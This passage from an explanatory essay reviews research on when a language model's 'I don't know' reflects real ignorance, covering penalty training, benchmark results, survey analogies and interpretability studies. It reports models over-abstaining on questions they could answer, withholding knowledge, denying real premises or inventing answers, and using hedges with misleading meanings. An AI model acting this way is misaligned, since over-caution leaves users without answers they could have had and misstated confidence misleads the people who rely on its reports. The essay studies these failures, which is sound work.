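A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 lost about three right answers for each error it removed. That is still a good trade if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. Scored that way, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.35 points per problem, the model trained with a penalty of 1 averages 0.25, and the baseline averages −0.25.

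High accuracy probably helped. A model that gets 88.6% of its answers right breaks even at a penalty of about 7.8, so a penalty of 10 is only slightly too harsh for it. Bottman and Oblomkov's model broke even at 2.34 and collapsed at four times that penalty. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Moderate penalties can produce selective abstention, but a penalty that is moderate for an accurate model can be too harsh for a less accurate one.

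The puzzles also show that abstention can depend on the attempt as well as the question. When the researchers let the model trained with a penalty of 1 try again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model reasons before deciding whether to answer, so it may abstain because one line of reasoning failed and then solve the puzzle on the next try. Counting such an abstention as a mistake would be too harsh, but abstaining doesn't mean the model can't solve the puzzle.

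Mohamadi and colleagues had less success in training one model to follow different penalties. They stated a penalty between 0 and 10 in each math prompt and scored the reply using that penalty. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstentions by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. The single model did slightly worse than one trained throughout on the average penalty of 3.6, so it had learned little about adjusting its threshold for abstaining.

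### What larger models would have to show

The models in these training experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and several key results come from a single run. Leading models are right much more often, so they should tolerate larger penalties. In the AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about three right answers for each wrong one, and Gemini 4 Carbon gave about twelve. They would score worse than a model that always abstains only if the penalty were above about 3 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 12 for Gemini 4 Carbon. A threshold of 99%, which might suit questions about drug doses, requires a penalty of 99. It is unknown whether training with that penalty would make either model more selective or make it abstain on every question.

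A developer can test whether rewards taught a model to abstain on the right questions by making it answer every question many times and measuring its success rate on each. The model should have declined few of the questions on which its success rate is well above the threshold, and most of those on which it is well below. A higher abstention rate alone would not show this.

The boundary between answering and abstaining should also move when the penalty changes, and it should hold for subjects and question formats that were not in training. Several runs would be necessary, because in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic experiments, sometimes one of two runs with identical settings collapsed and the other did not.

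## Whether a model's "I don't know" reports real ignorance

A model may abstain on the right questions for some reason other than not knowing the answers. Since the 1990s, political scientists have similarly argued about whether people who say "don't know" to a factual question, such as which party controls the House of Representatives, know more than they admit.

### People who say "don't know" to a factual question

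Surveys usually measure political knowledge by counting right answers, so a wrong answer and a "don't know" both score zero. *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (Mondak, 1999) argued that such scores may not be valid, because some people guess readily while others with the same knowledge say "don't know", a difference Mondak attributed largely to personality. Those who guess are sometimes right by luck, so they look better informed. Mondak recommended listing the possible answers and leaving out "don't know", as educational testers do.

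Leaving out the "don't know" option raises scores even if nobody who chose it was hiding knowledge. Suppose 45 of 100 people answer a four-option question correctly, 15 answer incorrectly and 40 say "don't know". If those 40 have to answer and they guess at random, about ten will be right, and the score will rise from 45% to about 55%.

To find hidden knowledge, researchers have to press people for an answer and compare the results with chance. If a share *h* of the people who said "don't know" really know the answer, and the rest pick at random among *m* options, the share who are right when pressed is

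*F* = *h* + (1 − *h*)/*m*.

With four options, 25% right means that nobody was hiding knowledge, and 40% right means that a fifth of them were.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. In 2011 Robert Luskin and John Bullock reported experiments in two national surveys that varied how strongly the survey discouraged "don't know" answers. On multiple-choice questions, discouraging them produced many more right answers, but the increase was mostly about what guessing would produce. On open-ended questions, where a blind guess seldom succeeds, the gain was real but small.

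*Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, a supplement to a paper on measuring learning, cites these and two other studies for an estimate that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know". The share of "don't know" answers that come from people who know the fact is a different figure, and it depends on how many people know it. If 95 people in 100 know an easy fact, about three of them will mark "don't know", and those three may account for half of all the "don't know" answers. If only ten know a hard fact, hardly any of the "don't know" answers will come from people who know it.

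*“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015) uses a statistical model that relates each reply to a person's overall knowledge. It finds that people who say "don't know" to a question tend to know less about politics than those who answer it incorrectly.

Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They got the same result on two, but on Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks, workers did hide knowledge by answering "don't know". Brown and Pope think these workers had learned to avoid errors from attention checks and other quality controls. Training that heavily penalizes wrong answers could have the same effect on a language model.

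### Making a model answer

A developer can give a model the same test by repeating the questions without the option to abstain. If the questions are open-ended, a random guess is almost never right, so nearly every right answer reflects something the model has learned.

In the invented example below, four models each answer 60 of 100 questions, get 48 right and abstain on the other 40. The developer then makes each model answer each of those 40 questions ten times.

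| Model | Average right out of 40 | Questions right all ten times | What the abstentions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (5%) | 0 | Ignorance |
| B | 32 (80%) | 32 | Mostly over-abstention |
| C | 16 (40%) | 16 | 16 cases of over-abstention, 24 of ignorance |
| D | 16 (40%) | 0 | Partial knowledge of all 40 answers |

An ordinary test would give all four models the same score. Model B is right 80% of the time both on the questions it answered and on those it declined, so its abstentions did not depend on what it knew. Models C and D have the same average, and we can distinguish them only by repeated attempts. Model D has a 40% chance of being right on each question, so it was right to abstain if the confidence threshold was 50% but should have answered if the threshold was 30%.

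In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) came close to running this test. They asked models about the video game Minecraft and usually gave them five passages from its wiki. Two of the models, called Trust-Align, had fine-tuning meant to make them abstain when they should. The smaller one declined 395 of 700 questions that the wiki answers. The model it was made from scored 43% on those 395 questions and, by calculation, about 57% on the other 305. For the larger one, the corresponding scores were 52% on the questions it declined and about 65% on the rest. The declined questions were therefore only somewhat harder, and the original models could have answered many of them.

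This is weaker evidence than making the Trust-Align models answer, because fine-tuning may have changed what they could do. But unless they had forgotten a great deal, they were more cautious than they needed to be.

Rewording a question is another check, since the wording shouldn't change whether a model knows the answer. Each question in the Minecraft test begins with a short story, such as one about a player riding a horse across the plains. When Thakur and colleagues removed the stories, all ten models they tested admitted ignorance more often on questions they had no way to answer. Part of the reason may be that retrieval also returned different wiki passages for the shorter questions.

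Instructions can have a much larger effect. In another of their experiments, models declined 5–19% of the answerable questions when they could use their own knowledge, and 33–78% when told to answer only from one supplied passage. A refusal under that instruction reflects what is in the passage, so a developer would be wrong to count it as an admission of ignorance.

### How often recent models abstain

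In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions of subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each description had to include three particular details, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A program first checked whether the model had abstained, which included refusing or deflecting as well as saying that it did not recognize the subject. It then compared each remaining reply with its subject's Wikipedia description. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

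| Model | Abstained | Described the right subject | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 78% | 22% |

GPT-oss-20B abstained most often, but half of its remaining replies still didn't match the subject. It should have abstained on more of those, whether or not it could have answered the questions it declined.

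GPT-5 mini made few such errors, but it described the right subject much less often than the older GPT-4.1 mini. If the two models know about the same amount, GPT-5 mini could have described the right subject in about 64% of the cases in which it abstained. But it may know less about obscure people and places. Its caution looks better on the Minecraft test. Without any wiki passages, it declined about a quarter of the answerable questions and still scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini, at 37.7% against 35.0%. It seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong there.

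Robertson and colleagues point to two smaller models in which abstention looks clearly useful. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the right subject 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained on 31% of questions and Gemma on 3%. Mismatched replies made up 30% of Llama's total and 59% of Gemma's. Llama's abstentions appear to have replaced errors rather than good answers, although the two models may know different things.

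All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, but today's leading models also differ widely in how often they abstain. The October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis imply that Gemini 4 Carbon abstained on about 36% of questions and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 10%. Gemini also gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions. It may have known the missing answers and withheld them, or it may never have learned them.

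### Saying that something does not exist

A model can also decline a question by denying its premise. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about things the Minecraft wiki first described after March 2025 and gave the models only older wiki pages. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. The answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

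Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, given no passages, invented a figure of eight points. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide zero points.

Thakur and colleagues count only the first kind of reply as a correct abstention. They also report results under a more lenient rule that accepts denials. The table averages results across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

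| What the model could consult | Admitted ignorance | Admitted ignorance or denied the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| Five passages | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Five passages, plus up to two more searches | 46.4% | 63.9% |

The choice of rule changes some of the conclusions. Under the strict rule, newer models are no better at abstaining than older ones, and when models have nothing to consult, letting them reason at length makes 8 of 13 worse. Under the lenient rule, newer models do better and reasoning makes little difference on average. With five passages, Cohere's Command A scores 69.7% under the strict rule and 72.0% under the lenient rule, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models score 35.1% and 73.9%.

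The strict rule is better for judging whether a model reports its ignorance. A model that has learned nothing about copper horse armor can't tell whether someone made the item up or the game's developers added it last month. If it denies that the item exists, it makes a claim about the game that its lack of knowledge doesn't support. But the denials may start from the same signal as an honest "I don't know", which is that the name matches nothing the model has learned. The prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and mentioning it might turn many denials into admissions of ignorance.

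### Signals inside the model

Making a model answer shows whether it could have answered, but not why it abstained. To find out why, researchers look at the model's internal activity.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models questions along with passages that sometimes lacked the answer. The models usually answered anyway. Yet a simple classifier fitted to 800 examples of a model's activations could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, including many unanswerable ones that the model had answered. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model what to reply if a question had no answer. On Natural Questions, this raised an 11-billion-parameter model's F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions from 5.7 to 85.6, but somewhat lowered its accuracy on answerable ones. The models'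 activations evidently contained information about answerability that their replies mostly did not reflect until the prompt mentioned unanswerable questions.

To find the parts of a model that favor answering or abstaining, Nguyen and colleagues wrote its preference for answering as a sum,

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ,

where each *v* is the contribution of one part of the model and κ is a remainder. Positive contributions favor answering and negative ones favor abstaining. They then attached a gate to each part, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. A gate that stayed open despite pressure to close marked a part that promotes answering, and one that stayed closed despite pressure to open marked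 a part that promotes abstaining.

In the typical model, only about 5% of the parts passed either test. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answering parts by ten, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions. But multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by up to 1,000 did little to stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

The experiment's labels record whether a question is answerable, not whether the model knows the answer, so they can't show whether an abstention is honest. Some of the answerable questions came without a passage, and a model with 3 billion parameters may well not know the answers. If it says so, the study counts that as a false abstention. A small classifier based on the activity of parts of the models made 2.5 times fewer false abstentions than the models did, but some of the abstentions it removed may have been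 true reports of ignorance.

A model might also use words of doubt consistently but with its own meanings. For example, it could use "perhaps" only when it is almost certain, which would mislead a reader. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They took a sentence from a model's reply, had the model answer the same question several more times, and used the share of new replies that did not contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence in it. Averaging this confidence over all of a model's sentences with "perhaps" gives the level of confidence that the word indicates for that model.

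The codes were not very stable. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 on other sets. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across question sets, but mainly because unhedged sentences ranked highest. Qwen3-32B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between sets, which fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

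So a model's hedging is some evidence of low confidence, but its choice of hedging phrase is much weaker evidence. This is mildly encouraging for "I don't know", which a model either says or doesn't. But confidence here is measured only by agreement between replies, which, as usual, misses mistakes that the model repeats.

### Learning to sound incapable

The clearest evidence that "I don't know" can have causes other than ignorance comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, in the voices of people with different beliefs about themselves, including one who believes she is incapable and one who believes she is capable. They then fine-tuned copies of several models, each on about 340 reactions from one person.

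They tested the copies on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Without a don't-know option, the accuracy of the "incapable" and "capable" copies of each model differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers then added "I don't know" to the choices and looked only at questions that both copies had answered correctly. The incapable copies gave that option 10–20% of the probability, compared with 3–4% for the capable copies. The pattern held in all five pairs of copies, which were made from three models.

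The incapable copies had not simply picked up the phrase "I don't know", which appeared in only 4 of their 343 training replies. It appeared in 5 of the replies from a person who believes she is worthless, but training on those had a smaller effect. Only 3 of the 173 events involved being tested or knowing something. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but luck can't explain why two copies with the same right answers differed so much.

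Wu and colleagues compared the two copies with each other, not with the original model, so the gap may come partly from the capable copies abstaining less than the original did. The incapable copies still gave most of the probability to actual answers. Even so, the two copies had the same knowledge but abstained at different rates because of how a fictional person had reacted to late buses. Describing the person in the prompt, without any training, had a similar effect in three of the four models tested.

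This is a practical problem for developers, who increasingly train assistants on first-person examples to give them a character. If a new version says "I don't know" more often, it may have become better at detecting questions it can't answer correctly, or it may only have learned to sound modest.

### When and because

A model's "I don't know" is honest only if the model does not know the answer and says so for that reason.

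Making the model answer the questions it declined tests the first condition. If it is rarely right, it did not know the answers. But a model that declines every question about an obscure person, whether or not it knows the answer, could also pass this test.

To test the second condition, a developer has to change which facts the model has and leave everything else alone. If the model abstains because it lacks a fact, it should start answering once it has learned the fact or has it in the prompt. It should also keep abstaining when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the question or the personality in the prompt. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues came closest to this test when they plugged different facts about invented people into one model.

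Two models in the Minecraft test made opposite mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to name the animal that scares off cave spiders, although the answer, armadillos, was in a passage in its context. GPT-OSS 120B at first said that its passages did not cover the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cutoff. After further searches returned a page about the Magma Cube, it claimed that the two were the same and described the Magma Cube instead.

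A model that is 80% sure of a drug dose may be right to withhold it if the threshold for answering is 95%, but "I don't know" describes its state poorly. "I'm not sure enough to say" would be more accurate, and the user would then know that there is an answer worth checking.
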